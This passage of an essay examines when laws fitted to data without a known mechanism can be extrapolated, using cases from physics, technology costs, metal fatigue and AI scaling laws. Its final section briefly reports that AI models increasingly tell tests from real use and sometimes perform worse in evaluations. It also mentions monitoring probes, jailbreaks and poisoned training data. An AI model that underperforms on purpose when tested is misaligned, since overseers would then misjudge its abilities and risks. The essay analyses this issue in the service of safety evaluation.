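People learned these facts by induction too. Chemists, for example, found that elements are uniform by testing many samples. Norton thinks this is less of a problem for his view than for the search for a general rule, because each fact rests on other particular facts, so nobody has to use a universal rule to justify itself. There may still be many of these supporting facts, and a forecaster can be wrong about any of them.

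Daniel Steel makes a different criticism in *The Facts of the Matter* (2022), arguing that the main disputes between theories of induction are about its aims and standards, and that facts about the case can't settle them. For example, the Bayesian information criterion, a rival to Akaike's, subtracts (d/2)·log n from log L, where n is the number of observations. With 100 observations, its penalty for each constant is 2.3, compared with Akaike's 1. If an extra constant raises log L by 1.5, Akaike's criterion keeps it and the Bayesian one drops it.

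Statisticians usually justify Akaike's criterion by how well the chosen model predicts, and the Bayesian criterion by how probable it is that the chosen model is true. Two statisticians with different aims could agree on every fact about the data and still choose different models. Norton can answer that facts decide how well each criterion serves its aim, but someone still has to choose the aim. The aim of extrapolation is clear enough, and neither criterion serves it directly, so the dispute matters less here than in statistics.

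### Invariance

Woodward (2018), in *Laws*, defines laws as generalizations that remain invariant under various sorts of changes. If he is right, people can learn how far to trust a relation by changing the conditions and checking whether it still holds, even if they have no idea why it does. Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, give the example of a plant whose height follows

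Y = a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + U,

where Y is the height, X₁ the amount of water, X₂ the amount of fertilizer and U everything else. Nobody would call this a law of nature, but if an extra litre of water makes the plant about a₁ taller, the equation correctly describes part of what the height depends on. It is also fragile. A high-pressure hose can deliver the right amount of water and damage the plant, and a whole season's water on the last day won't make it grow.

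Hitchcock and Woodward treat invariance as a matter of degree. By Galileo's law of free fall, h = 4.9t², an object takes 4.5 seconds to fall 100 metres. The law holds for many heights, but on Mars the same fall takes about 7.3 seconds. Newton's theory gives both times because it includes the planet's mass and radius as variables, while in Galileo's law they are fixed in the constant 4.9. In general, a relation that fails when background conditions change has left out a variable that matters.

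They also use invariance against formulas like Goodman's. Suppose that someone has tested falls from exactly 10, 20 and 30 metres and proposes

h + (h − 10)(h − 20)(h − 30) = 4.9t².

The added product is zero at the three tested heights, so the formula fits those measurements perfectly. At 15 metres the product is 375, and the formula gives a fall time of 8.9 seconds when the true time is 1.7 seconds. Hitchcock and Woodward require a relation to hold throughout some range around the actual values. One more test, at 15 metres, would show that this formula is wrong without any theory of gravity.

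Lange (1999), in *Laws, Counterfactuals, Stability, and Degrees of Lawhood*, denies that laws and accidental regularities lie on a single scale. Accidental regularities can hold under many hypothetical changes. If all fifty pears on a tree are ripe, a fifty-first would probably have been ripe too, since it would have had the same weather. Some accidental regularities hold under changes that would make a law false. If copper had been an insulator, the wires now on the table would still have been made of copper, but the law that copper conducts electricity would have been false.

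In another test, Lange considers whether a set of truths would still have held under every supposition about what happens in the world that doesn't contradict the set. The laws of nature, together with everything about the world that follows from them, pass this test. The set fails once it includes an accident, such as the fact that none of the dry matches in a certain book ever lights. The supposition that someone strikes one of them doesn't contradict the enlarged set, which doesn't include the facts that the match is dry and that there is oxygen in the room. But if someone had struck it, it would have lit. Lange therefore holds that laws and accidents differ in kind.

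Lange's test may well be right about the fundamental laws, but it gives little help with fitted ones. Boyle's law fails at 1,000 atmospheres, a pressure that the laws of nature allow, and the rule about the pears fails if the spring is cold enough. Neither belongs to Lange's set, yet an engineer has far better reason to rely on Boyle's law. Woodward's degrees of invariance can express that difference.

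Testing for invariance also has a practical limit, because experimenters learn only whether a regularity survives the changes they make. DeepMind changed the training schedule, which Kaplan and colleagues had held fixed, and found that the rule for dividing compute depended on it. For a trend such as Moore's law, nobody can change the year. The nearest substitute is to vary the investment, research or production behind the trend, but the history of a single industry contains few clean experiments of that kind.

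### Universality

In some physical systems, most of the mechanism doesn't matter. When a liquid and its vapour are heated in a sealed vessel, the liquid becomes less dense and the vapour denser, until the two become identical at the critical temperature Tc, which is 31 °C for carbon dioxide. Just below Tc, the difference between their densities is proportional to (1 − T/Tc)^β, with β close to 0.33. In 1945 the British chemist E. A. Guggenheim showed that measurements for eight substances fell on nearly the same curve when he rescaled temperature and density. As it warms, a magnet in which each atom can point in only two opposite directions loses its magnetism in the same way, with the same exponent.

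The van der Waals equation gives 0.5 for the exponent that describes how the density difference between liquid and gas shrinks near the critical temperature, Tc. If the temperature moves a thousand times closer to Tc, an exponent of 0.5 makes the difference 32 times smaller, while the measured exponent makes it only about 10 times smaller. In 1971 the American physicist Kenneth Wilson showed how to explain the measured value with a method called renormalization.

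1. Divide the atoms into cubes of eight, and replace each cube with a single arrow that shows the direction most of its atoms point in.
2. Shrink the picture by half, so that the arrows are as far apart as the atoms were. Work out what forces between the arrows would produce the same large-scale behaviour.
3. Repeat. Exactly at Tc, the magnet has patches of every size, and the forces settle down to fixed values.
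4. Near those values, each round multiplies any remaining difference by a constant factor. A difference in temperature from Tc roughly triples, and an outside magnetic field grows about 5.6-fold. All other differences shrink, the slowest of them to about 56% of its size, so after ten rounds only 0.3% of it is left.
5. The exponent comes from the differences that grow. Tripling the distance from Tc multiplies the magnetization by 1.43, and 3^0.33 is 1.43.

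The exact strength and shape of the forces between atoms are among the differences that matter less the closer a system is to Tc. A fluid behaves like the magnet because each small region of it is either denser or less dense than average, just as each arrow in the magnet points in one of two directions. Someone could therefore extrapolate the power law towards Tc without knowing how carbon dioxide molecules attract each other.

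The exponent is universal, but the critical temperature and the coefficient differ from one substance to another, and the power law holds only close to Tc. The exponent also depends on the number of dimensions and on how freely the spins can turn. It is 1/8 for a two-dimensional magnet and about 0.37 for a three-dimensional one whose spins can point in any direction. Predicting the exponent therefore requires knowing some facts about the system.

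Those facts are much easier to obtain than a full mechanism, though. Guggenheim's comparison also came a quarter of a century before Wilson's explanation, so people can find evidence of universality by collecting very different systems and checking whether they agree. They then have to be careful about which features the systems share. Graner and Dubrulle's argument about the disk around the young Sun explains why the planets' spacing follows a geometric progression, whatever the details, but it doesn't explain any particular ratio. Titius's formula used a ratio of 2, but the ratio varies from system to system, much as the critical temperature varies between fluids.

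### A hard case: Koide's formula

The electron, the muon and the tau are particles with the same electric charge and very different masses, of 0.511, 105.7 and about 1,777 MeV (a unit physicists use for particle masses). The Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles, doesn't predict these numbers. In 1982 the Japanese physicist Yoshio Koide proposed that

Q = (mₑ + m_μ + m_τ)/(√mₑ + √m_μ + √m_τ)² = 2/3.

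If the electron, muon and tau had equal masses, Q would be 1/3, and if one were vastly heavier than the others, Q would be close to 1. Koide's formula sets Q to 2/3, exactly halfway between, so the electron and muon masses determine the tau mass. In *Charged Lepton Mass Formula*, Koide (2007) recalls deriving the formula from a speculative model in which particles are made of smaller parts.

1. Let x be √m_τ. The other two square roots add up to 0.715 + 10.279 = 10.994, and the other two masses to 106.17.
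2. The formula becomes x² + 106.17 = (2/3)(x + 10.994)².
3. This rearranges to x² − 43.98x + 76.78 = 0.
4. The solutions are x = 42.154 and x = 1.821, which correspond to masses of 1,776.97 and 3.3 MeV. The heavy one is the tau.

In 1982 the best measurements put the tau's mass at about 1,784 ± 3 MeV, so Koide's formula seemed slightly wrong. In 1992 an experiment in Beijing measured it at about 1,776.9 ± 0.5 MeV, and the current value is 1,776.93 ± 0.09 MeV. Koide's prediction is within that error, and he made it before there was an accurate tau mass to fit the formula to.

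The Koide ratio Q now equals 2/3 to within the measurement error of about 5 millionths. If Q were equally likely to fall anywhere between 1/3 and 1, the odds against such a close match would be about 70,000 to 1. But Hübner (2026), in *A minimization theorem for the Koide ratio and its Standard Model calibration*, declines to give odds for the formula, because they depend on how one assumes the masses would be distributed without it. Good and Efron faced the same problem when assessing Bode's law of planetary distances.

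The odds also depend on how many other formulas people might have tried. One can write the three square roots as the heights of three equally spaced points on a circle, and the angle that fixes the points' positions is then 0.22223 radians, very close to 2/9. *Remark on Koide's Z3-symmetric parametrization of quark masses* (2012) takes the angle to be exactly 2/9, without assuming Koide's formula, and gets a tau mass of 1,776.966 MeV. This differs from Koide's value by 0.003 MeV, far less than experimenters can measure today, but the electron and muon masses are known accurately enough to show that the two formulas can't both be exactly true. A 1992 formula, 125m_τ = 6(351m_μ − 136mₑ), gives 1,776.80 MeV, which was closer than Koide's value to the measured value in 2010, 1,776.82 MeV.

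Koide called the match with 2/9 an amazing coincidence and advised against taking it seriously unless someone could explain it. The best evidence for his formula is that it predicted the tau mass before experimenters measured it accurately. Physicists noticed the 2/9 match only after that measurement, so it lacks this support.

Hübner shows one way to check the results of such searches. He noticed that adding the charm quark to the three leptons gives a value of Q very close to the lowest that any fourth mass could give. He then ran the same test on the other combinations of two or three known particles plus one more. The combination with charm ranked 24th out of 2,640, which is good but not extraordinary, and he calls the match a coincidence that depends on how the quark's mass is defined.

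The accuracy of the lepton formula also depends on how mass is defined, because quantum effects make a particle's mass vary slightly with the energy at which physicists define it. *Another relation among the neutrino mass-squared differences?* (2026) puts the error in Koide's formula at about 0.001% for pole masses, roughly the masses of freely moving particles, but at about 0.2% for masses defined at higher energies. *Effective flavor interaction for the charged-lepton mass hierarchy and the Koide relation* (2026) gives Q as about 0.6679, rather than 2/3, at the energy of the Z boson, a particle about 50 times heavier than the tau. A deeper theory would most naturally fix the masses at high energies, where the formula is less accurate.

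*Family gauge symmetry as an origin of Koide's mass formula* (Sumino, 2009) proposes new forces that would cancel the quantum corrections and leave Koide's formula accurate for pole masses. Nobody has found these forces. Other models reach the formula by assuming something close to it. *A Catalog of Lepton Mass Textures from Koide and Alikhanov Relations* (2026) builds it into the masses from the start, and *Charged-Lepton Koide Geometry from a Green-Dressed Compact Family Cycle* (Shulga, 2026) explicitly assumes the geometry behind it. After more than 40 years, none of the explanations is generally accepted.

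An exact match can be an accident. Lange gives an example that nineteenth-century chemists knew. Nitrogen has an atomic weight of 14, and the weights of chain-shaped hydrocarbons such as methane and ethane differ by multiples of 14, because each extra link adds one carbon atom (12) and two hydrogen atoms (1 each). Many chemists considered each fact a law and the match between them a coincidence.

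### The accounts against the cases

The table applies the four ideas to some of the best-known cases. As far as possible, it uses only what people knew before they extended each formula.

| Regularity | Few constants for the data? | Facts that justified extending it? | Held when conditions changed? | Detail known not to matter? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kepler's third law | Yes | No | Yes, for Jupiter's moons | No | Accurate to about 0.1% |
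| Balmer's formula | Yes | Partly | Yes, for starlight | No | Held for more lines, failed for n = 3 |
| Boyle's law | Yes | No | Yes, up to four atmospheres | No | Failed at high pressure |
| Wien's formula | Yes | Partly | No, c₂ drifted | Yes, the cavity's material | Failed at long wavelengths |
| Titius–Bode law | No | No | Nobody could test this | No | Held twice, then failed at Neptune |
| Moore's law | Barely | Partly | Nobody could test this | No | Slowed, then held for decades |
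| Pearl and Reed's curve | Yes | Partly | Nobody tested this | No | Held for 40 years, then failed |
| AIDS projection | Barely | No, surveys contradicted it | Nobody tested this | No | Failed within three years |
| Phillips curve | Yes | No | Yes, from 1948 to 1957 | No | Failed once people expected inflation |
| Neural scaling laws | Yes | Disputed | Partly | Disputed | Forecast GPT-4's loss, but needed large corrections |
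| Koide's formula | Yes | No | No, off by 0.2% at high energy | No | Correct for the tau |

Requiring a law to have few constants for the data it fits rules out very little here. The requirement counts clearly against the Titius–Bode law, but Wien's formula, the population curve and the Phillips curve all met it and still failed outside the range their data covered.

Background facts from surveys of blood samples would have prevented the AIDS forecast. Most of the other formulas had no comparable fact for or against them, as is usual for a law without a mechanism. Kepler's third law and Boyle's law had little more support of this kind than the Titius–Bode law, so a lack of such facts is a reason for doubt but a poor predictor of failure.

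Where people could check whether a law's constants stayed the same under different conditions, this was a better guide to extrapolation than universality. Lummer and Pringsheim had to keep changing the constant c₂ in Wien's radiation law to fit their measurements, before Rubens and Kurlbaum showed how badly the law failed. Universality didn't help physicists judge Wien's law. They knew that the radiation from a cavity doesn't depend on what its walls are made of, so any correct formula would hold for all materials, but they couldn't use this to tell whether Wien's formula was correct.

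The accounts disagree most about Koide's formula. Koide adjusted no constant to fit the masses, and the formula made a precise prediction that came true, so by the standard of restraint it deserves more trust than anything else in the table. But no background facts support it, and it fits less well when physicists define the masses at a different energy. There is also almost nothing to extrapolate it to, since only three charged leptons are known. More accurate measurements of the tau's mass can test it further, but even a tenfold improvement would not settle whether the match reflects something in nature or is a coincidence, given how many formulas people could have tried.

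The table can't give a success rate for any of the four ideas, because these are famous cases and some of the entries depend on hindsight. It does include one clear failure of invariance as a guide. The Phillips curve had passed what looked like a severe test, but nobody had tested it under the change that broke it, a lasting rise in expected inflation. Friedman and Phelps knew to ask about that change because they started from what workers want.

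## How much trust does a law without a mechanism deserve?

Someone who can't explain a trend can still find out how wrong forecasts from similar trends have been. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) did this for the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer, and derived a formula for how large the errors should be. Engineers use fitted laws to decide how long an aircraft wing can stay in service, but they add safety margins and inspections in case the laws are wrong. Both approaches bear on a current dispute over whether AI scaling laws can support a claim, made before a model is trained, that it will be safe.

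### How forecast errors grow

Farmer and Lafond generalize Moore's law to any cost that changes by a roughly constant percentage each year. Let y be the natural logarithm of the cost. In their model

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ,

where μ, the drift, is the average yearly change and nₜ is a random shock with a typical size (standard deviation) of σ. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. It differs from a straight line with points scattered around it, because the shocks accumulate. If a factory finds a cheaper process one year, its costs stay lower in every later year.

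To forecast τ years ahead, one extends the average change of the last m years. The size of the error follows in four steps.

1. The average of m yearly changes differs from the true drift by a random amount with variance σ²/m. (Variance is the square of the standard deviation, and the variances of independent errors add up.)
2. The forecast repeats this mistake in each of τ years, which contributes a variance of τ²σ²/m.
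3. Meanwhile τ new shocks occur, and together they contribute τσ².
4. The new shocks are independent of the old ones, so the variance of the forecast error is σ²(τ + τ²/m).

For solar panels σ is about 0.15. The table shows the typical error of a forecast based on ten yearly changes.

| Years ahead | Variance from new shocks | Variance from doubt about the slope | Typical error in the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
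| 5 | 5σ² | 2.5σ² | a factor of 1.5 |
| 20 | 20σ² | 40σ² | a factor of 3.2 |

Most of the uncertainty in a five-year forecast comes from future shocks, but at 20 years two-thirds of it comes from not knowing the slope. Doubt about the slope contributes τ/m times as much variance as the new shocks do, so it dominates once the forecast period τ is longer than the data period m. This ratio doesn't depend on σ or on the technology. METR's fastest estimate of the growth in AI time horizons was based on about two years of models. If time horizons behave like this random walk, extending that trend for six years would make doubt about the slope contribute three times as much variance as the new shocks.

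### Hindcasts of 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula with hindcasts. For each past year, they fitted the drift to the previous six years of costs and forecast up to 20 years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs. Transistor costs fell by about 40% a year, while the cost of milk fell by about 2%. To pool the errors from such different technologies, they divided each error by the size the formula predicts.

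The errors grew with the forecasting horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attributed the excess to autocorrelation, the tendency of one unusual year to follow another in the same direction. They added θ times the previous year's shock to each year's change. For long forecasts, this multiplies the variance by about (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²). The best match to the errors was θ = 0.63, which gives a factor of 1.9.

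When they estimated θ from the individual cost series instead, it averaged about 0.25, which gives a factor of only 1.5. The higher value may therefore be making up for something the model leaves out. Still, they adjusted only one number, and the formula then matched the errors at nearly all 20 horizons. Forecasts also improved with more past data, up to 16 years, which suggests that the drifts were fairly steady.

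Farmer and Lafond used 33 yearly changes in the price of solar panels to forecast the price in 2030. Their median forecast was that it would fall to about 18% of its 2013 level, with a 5% chance that panels would be no cheaper. By the end of 2024, Chinese manufacturers were selling panels for roughly $0.10 a watt, which was below the median forecast of about $0.27 for that year but within the 95% range of about $0.06 to $1.30. Experts have sometimes done much worse. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by about a factor of three.

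The hindcasts probably make forecasting look easier than it was. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not improved significantly, including nuclear power, which became more expensive. They judged this from each technology's whole record, but a forecaster in the past wouldn't have known which to leave out. About three-quarters of the remaining 53 are chemicals or metals, and much of that data comes from a book published in 1972. The hindcasts therefore largely miss the oil shock of 1973–74, one of the worst surprises for the chemical industry, which makes many of these products from oil.

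### Moore's law against Wright's law

In 1936 the American engineer Theodore Wright reported that the cost of building an aeroplane falls by a constant percentage each time the total number built doubles. In Wright's law, cost is proportional to cumulative production raised to the power ω. For solar panels ω is −0.38, so the cost falls by 23% each time cumulative production doubles.

Wright's law looks more like an explanation than Moore's does, because people learn by making things, not from the mere passage of time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey et al., 2017) compared the two laws on 51 technologies. Even when given the true future production figures, which a real forecaster wouldn't have, Wright's law predicted only slightly better than Moore's.

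This happens because production usually grows exponentially. If x rises by a steady amount r each year, the logarithm of the cost changes by ωr each year, which is Moore's law with μ = ωr. For solar panels r is 0.318, so ωr is −0.121, and the measured drift is also −0.121. Cumulative production is also much smoother than yearly production. According to a formula derived by Lafond and colleagues, if production grows by 10% a year on average and this rate varies by 10 percentage points, the growth of cumulative production varies by only about 2 points. The two laws are therefore almost impossible to tell apart in such data.

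The two laws differ when someone changes the rate of production. Suppose a government's subsidies double the growth rate of cumulative solar production. Under Wright's law, the yearly fall in cost would rise from about 11% to about 21%. If time alone matters, it would stay at 11%. Lafond and colleagues stress that nobody has established that production causes the fall in cost, and some of the causation must run the other way, since cheaper panels sell better. The good hindcasts are therefore a reason to trust either law if production continues to grow as before, but not to trust Wright's law as a guide to subsidies. Using it as a guide would require evidence of invariance from cases where production changed for some outside reason.

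### The break that the formula leaves out

The error formula assumes that μ and σ never change. Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that trends sometimes break and that they did not model this. They point out that a few of their series contain breaks, so the measured errors include the effects, and that the breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. This is a fair answer for an average over many technologies, but it is less reassuring for someone who depends on one of them.

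From 1993 until its rapid rise stopped in 2004, the clock speed of desktop processors had a drift of 0.37 a year. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster are also noisier, and if their relation for costs holds for clock speeds, σ would be about 0.30. With 11 years of data and the correction for autocorrelation, the 95% range for the next 20 years runs from a 3-fold to an 800,000-fold increase. A range that wide is almost no help to a chip designer, and the actual increase, 1.6-fold, still fell below it. Dennard's 1974 calculation of leakage current gave a much better warning, because leakage current eventually stopped the trend.

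### Paris's law and cracks in metal

Metal parts can break under loads far too small to break them once, if the load is repeated often enough. A crack grows a little each time. In 1963 Paul Paris and Fazil Erdogan of Lehigh University proposed a power law for its growth:

da/dN = C·(ΔK)ᵖ.

Here a is the length of the crack, N is the number of load cycles, and C and p are constants that engineers measure for each metal. ΔK describes how much the stress near the tip of the crack varies in each cycle. For a simple crack it is S√(πa), where S is the variation in the stress on the whole part. Theories of what happens at the tip have given values of 2 or 4 for the exponent p, but for many steels it is about 3, so engineers fit p to test data.

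A crack grows faster as it lengthens, because ΔK rises with its length. In a common structural steel under a stress that varies by 150 megapascals, a 2-millimetre crack takes about 236,000 cycles to reach 20 millimetres, and the last 10 millimetres take only 45,000 of them. If the stress is 10% higher than expected, the part lasts about 25% fewer cycles, because the growth rate rises with the cube of the stress and 1.1³ is 1.33.

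Aircraft engineers rely on this law, but not on it alone. In December 1969 a US Air Force F-111 lost a wing after only about 100 hours of flight because the factory had missed a crack in a steel fitting. The Air Force then told designers to assume that critical parts leave the factory with cracks, typically of 1.27 millimetres. Engineers also schedule inspections to find cracks before they become dangerous. In the example above, suppose that inspectors can reliably find a 5-millimetre crack and that the part breaks when the crack reaches 20 millimetres. Paris's law predicts that this growth will take about 109,000 cycles, so inspecting every 54,000 cycles gives inspectors two chances to find the crack. Even if it grows almost twice as fast as predicted, they will still have one chance.

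Engineers also know roughly where the law fails. Very short cracks and cracks close to breaking the part can grow faster than it predicts, and salt water speeds up growth in many metals. These limits came from tests on the same alloys under the conditions in which they would be used.

These precautions still depend on knowing how the part will fail. In 1988 part of the roof of an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 tore off in flight, killing a flight attendant. The aircraft had made nearly 90,000 flights, and inspectors had missed many small cracks along a row of rivets, which had joined up. Each crack alone might have been harmless for a long time, and a calculation for a single crack would not have predicted the failure.

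### The fatigue limit

Engineers had an even more reassuring fitted law for steel. In the 1850s and 1860s the German railway engineer August Wöhler tested axle steel under repeated loads. The smaller the load, the more cycles the steel survived, and below a certain stress it did not seem to break at all. In later tests on many steels, the curve of stress against lifetime also became flat, somewhere between one million and ten million cycles. Engineers called the stress at which it flattened the fatigue limit, and assumed that a part kept below it would last forever.

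Most of the tests stopped at about ten million cycles, for practical reasons. A machine that applies 50 loads a second takes a little over two days to reach ten million, but more than seven months to reach a billion. Real parts go through many more cycles than that ten million; the axle of a high-speed train, for example, completes a billion turns in about 3 million kilometres.

From the 1980s, researchers ran much longer tests, some on machines that vibrate the metal 20,000 times a second and reach a billion cycles in 14 hours. Many high-strength steels broke at stresses below their supposed limit. The cracks often started at tiny impurities deep inside the metal, whereas in shorter tests they had usually started at the surface. In 1999 the French engineer Claude Bathias argued that no metal has an infinite fatigue life. Other researchers think some softer steels do have a limit, or something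 close to one.

The flat part of the curve was real, but it described only one kind of failure. A slower kind developed inside the metal, and no test to ten million cycles could have shown it. In this case the error was small enough for ordinary safety margins to cover. Some recommendations for welded structures now lower the safe stress by about 10% for each tenfold increase in cycles. At ten billion cycles it would be about 27% below the old limit, so a part designed with a safety factor of 1.5 would still survive.

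### Error bars for neural scaling laws

An AI company that fits a scaling law to small training runs usually gets a single forecast for a large one, with no indication of how wrong it might be. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) calls this too risky for decisions about compute and proposes a Bayesian method. A Bayesian forecaster starts with a probability for each possible curve and updates these probabilities as measurements arrive, so it produces a range of forecasts.

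They generated 1.6 million artificial scaling curves. Some fell smoothly, some changed slope up to three times, and some rose before falling again, as in double descent. They then trained a transformer to predict probabilities for the rest of a curve from its first part. On 72 real curves for image recognition, the transformer's typical error was about 2.8%, compared with 4.1% for the best conventional fit, which joins several power laws. On curves with double descent, the errors were 3.4% for the transformer and 4.7% for the conventional fit. Older methods did slightly better on some very simple language curves.

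When the visible part of an artificial curve was falling, Lee and colleagues made sure that the hidden part contained no further break, a choice that matters a great deal for how much to trust the ranges. They explain that an unexpected break is too hard to predict, and that allowing for one would make the ranges so wide that the forecasts would be poor. In one of their examples, the network was given only the first fall of a double-descent curve and failed to predict the rise.

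This is a sensible choice for planning a budget, because if the loss is a few percent higher than forecast, the company has only wasted some money. But the ranges are this narrow because they leave out breaks, as Farmer and Lafond's formula does. They measure how uncertain the forecast is if the curve continues in the same way, and for safety it often matters more whether it will.

### Can a scaling law show that an untrained model will be safe?

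A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Bengio and colleagues report that some AI companies refer to safety cases in their frontier safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. Twelve companies published or updated such a framework in 2025. Several of the frameworks include if-then commitments, which require a company to add specified safeguards once a model reaches a specified level of ability.

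Companies can test a finished model directly, but a forecast matters earlier, when they are deciding whether to train a model and how closely to guard it during training. The first argument for using scaling laws to make this forecast is their record. For example, OpenAI extrapolated further than most engineers would when it forecast GPT-4's loss.

Researchers have also begun to fit scaling laws to safety measures. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) studies probes, which are small classifiers that monitor a language model by reading its internal activity. Across 20 models from five families, the lowest error a probe could reach fell as a power law in model size. Laws fitted to the smallest models in a family predicted the error for the next larger one to within 0.02 in 72% of cases. This is useful for choosing a monitor, but more than a quarter of the forecasts missed by more than 0.02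 only one model size beyond the data.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes a separate law for each risk, giving the effort needed to keep a model of capability N at a fixed level of safety. In a preregistered test, the compute needed to make text classifiers resist deliberately misleading inputs grew as N^0.60, so a tenfold increase in N required about four times as much (between 2.6 and 6 times within the margin of error). Pretraining compute grew faster, so the compute needed for defence became smaller relative to pretraining compute as models scaled. The researchers do not claim that this holds for the risks of AI assistants. A good result for one risk is also little evidence about another. In studies the paper cites, larger models were more sycophantic and more vulnerable to poisoned training data, while resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards)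 did not depend on size.

Supporters can also point to how engineers handle cracks. Developers don't have to extrapolate far if they keep stopping to test. The first version of Anthropic's safety policy, in 2023, required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is compute adjusted for better algorithms. It also set the warning level low enough that a model reaching it should need about six times more effective compute to become dangerous. The margin was wider than the gap between tests, as with the crack that inspectors have two chances to find. There is some evidence that forecasts work over this distance. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes a law that uses only small models to predict whether an ability will appear in models trained with up to four times more compute.

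The main argument against trusting these forecasts is that they predict the wrong quantity. Paris's law predicts the length of the crack, which is what breaks the part, but these forecasts predict loss, which doesn't determine how a model behaves. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) reports tests of robot planning in 18 open models with between 3 billion and 671 billion parameters. The share of workable plans ranged from 0.4% to 99.3%, while the score for "safety intention", which separates safe choices from skill at planning, rose only from 37.6% to 56.9%. The larger models produced safer plans overall, mainly because they were better planners. Anyone extrapolating from planning ability would have badly overestimated how much safer the models would become.

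Dangerous abilities may also lie outside the tested range, like the cracks inside the steel. The same survey notes that sudden transitions make extrapolation fail for individual abilities. At the recent growth rate, training compute increases fourfold in only 12 to 20 months. Abilities can even change without further training. Bengio and colleagues give the example of models that became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. A developer who had tested the same model before then would have underestimated its ability.

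A steel bar breaks at the same load in a laboratory as in a bridge if the conditions match, but a language model may also behave differently because it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and that in some experiments they have performed worse in evaluations than elsewhere. If a model does this more as it becomes more capable, its test results could continue along a smooth, reassuring trend while its real abilities grew. More tests of the same kind would make the fitted line look more certain without correcting the error.

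Even honest tests can't establish a very low failure rate. If a model passes 3,000 tests without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence. A service that handled a million similar requests a day might fail 1,000 times a day. For airliner systems, regulators expect catastrophic failures less than once in a billion flight hours, and showing this by testing would take about 3 billion hours without a failure. Aircraft engineers instead argue from how parts fail and from backups that fail independently. These arguments depend on mechanisms. Bengio and colleagues conclude that computer scientists can't yet give "robust, quantifiable assurances" that AI systems will avoid particular harmful behaviours.

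The two sides disagree less than it seems, because they usually have different claims in mind. A fitted law can reasonably support the claim that a model trained in the same way, with four times the compute, will score within a certain range on a particular test. A developer can also use the law to decide when to stop and test again. The claim that the model will be safe covers every ability it might have and every way people might use it. No one has fitted a curve to all of that, and extending the existing curves, however accurately, isn't evidence that the model will be safe. A developer who wants to begin training would need other support for the safety claim, such as keeping the model isolated and treating it as dangerous until tests suggest otherwise.

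Developers could make the narrower claims much more trustworthy by doing what Farmer and Lafond did. Before training each model, they could publish a forecast of its score on tests of dangerous abilities, with a 95% range, and afterwards report the result, whatever it was. After a few dozen forecasts, outsiders could check whether about 95% of the results fell within their ranges. Farmer and Lafond could check thousands of old forecasts because the costs of chemicals and transistors were already on record. Hardly any such record exists for dangerous abilities. Bengio and colleagues also note that there is no established way to check a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable before it releases a model.
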